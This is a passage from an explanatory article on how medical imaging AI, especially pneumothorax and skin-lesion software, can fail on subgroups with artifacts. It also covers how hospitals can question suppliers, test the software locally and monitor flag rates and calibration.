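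FDA clearance can depend largely on a product's overall performance. Hillis and colleagues counted an AUC above 0.95 as a pass, based on an FDA benchmark for triage software. The product they tested passed easily, and the FDA cleared that version, although its specificity was below 50% on images with drains.

Published summaries often omit results for even basic subgroups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* that the FDA had approved 1,247 AI-assisted devices by May 2025. They cite a review in which fewer than 19% of approved devices reported results by age and fewer than 4% gave information on race or ethnicity. Results by artifact are unlikely to be reported more often, because patient records usually contain age but not whether a ruler was in the photograph.

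Testing before approval is often limited too. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) cites a review in which only 5% of FDA-cleared radiology AI devices had undergone prospective testing, and nearly half of the FDA's summaries left out the study design or sample size. In the paper's own test of software for detecting blood clots in the lungs, sensitivity was 86.8% and specificity was 99.1%, compared with 94.9% and 90.1% in the maker's FDA submission. Because specificity was higher, a stricter cutoff for flagging clots could explain much of the lower sensitivity without any artifact.

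Professional bodies can be more specific than the law. The American College of Radiology publishes a specification for pneumothorax software that includes current, newly placed and former chest tubes among the characteristics of a case. It also lists skin folds as the most common cause of false positives. The specification has no legal force, but a hospital could use such a list to decide which results to request from a supplier.

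### What a hospital can do

Before buying pneumothorax software, a hospital can ask for its sensitivity in patients without a drain and its specificity in patients with one, both at the cutoff it will use. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* describes a pneumothorax model and comes close to reporting both. It gives a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of 84% overall, compared with 68% and 85% on images without drains. It also reports that drain images account for 19% of false positives, down from 40% before the developers addressed the problem and close to the 16% expected if drains had no effect. The paper justifies a cutoff that favors specificity on the grounds that a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm, but that is a reason to favor sensitivity.

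The hospital can then test the software locally with a protocol like the one for a single suspected artifact. Even a small sample can reveal a serious failure. If the software finds only 10 of 20 untreated pneumothoraces, its true sensitivity is probably between 30% and 70%, which is too low for a clinic that expected 82%. Confirming good performance takes more cases. If the software finds 45 of 50, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

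Clinics can easily keep some artifacts out of the image. Winkler and colleagues advise against skin markings in images meant for a classifier, so a clinic can photograph each lesion before anyone draws on it. It can also leave out rulers and stickers and take a second photograph if the doctor needs a scale. Staff can't leave drains or side markers out of radiographs, so subgroup tests and monitoring matter more there.

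The simplest thing to monitor is the share of images the software flags, for each machine and ward. GE's software flagged 1,402 of 12,728 portable radiographs, or 11%. At that rate, a hospital that takes 1,000 such images a week should expect about 110 alarms, and the weekly count would usually vary between about 90 and 130 by chance alone. Repeated images of the same patients would widen that range somewhat. A drop to 70 in the week after a change of markers would be a good reason to check for missed cases. A stable count would not rule out a problem, because extra false alarms could replace lost true ones.

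Monitoring should also check calibration, meaning whether about 70% of the patients who score 70% have the disease. This would catch the shift in scores from a new marker even if the AUC stayed the same. Developers rarely provide a calibration baseline for comparison. In Phuntsho and colleagues' review of adapted pretrained models, only 10 of 705 studies reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

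A hospital may not know which artifact to look for. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested a method that needs no artifact labels and instead groups images by their features and a network's predictions. They applied it to a network that detects enlarged hearts in CheXpert Plus, an expanded version of CheXpert. The network's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups the method found, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 across groups based on labels such as age, sex and X-ray view.

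Broad labels hid some of the variation in sensitivity. Sensitivity was 43% for all images with support devices, close to the overall 47%, but two of the discovered groups in which such devices were prominent had sensitivities of 39% and 15%. Pacemakers helped define one of the worst-performing groups, even though only 200 test images had a pacemaker label.

Some of the differences come from the method itself. It uses the network's predictions to form the groups, so it can put images that the network calls positive into one group, which will then have high sensitivity and low specificity almost automatically. In the most extreme group, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 2%. That group's AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.86 overall, is better evidence of a real problem. A person would still have to look at the images to work out what they have in common, and the researchers couldn't fully explain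 several of the groups even with more than 80 kinds of label.
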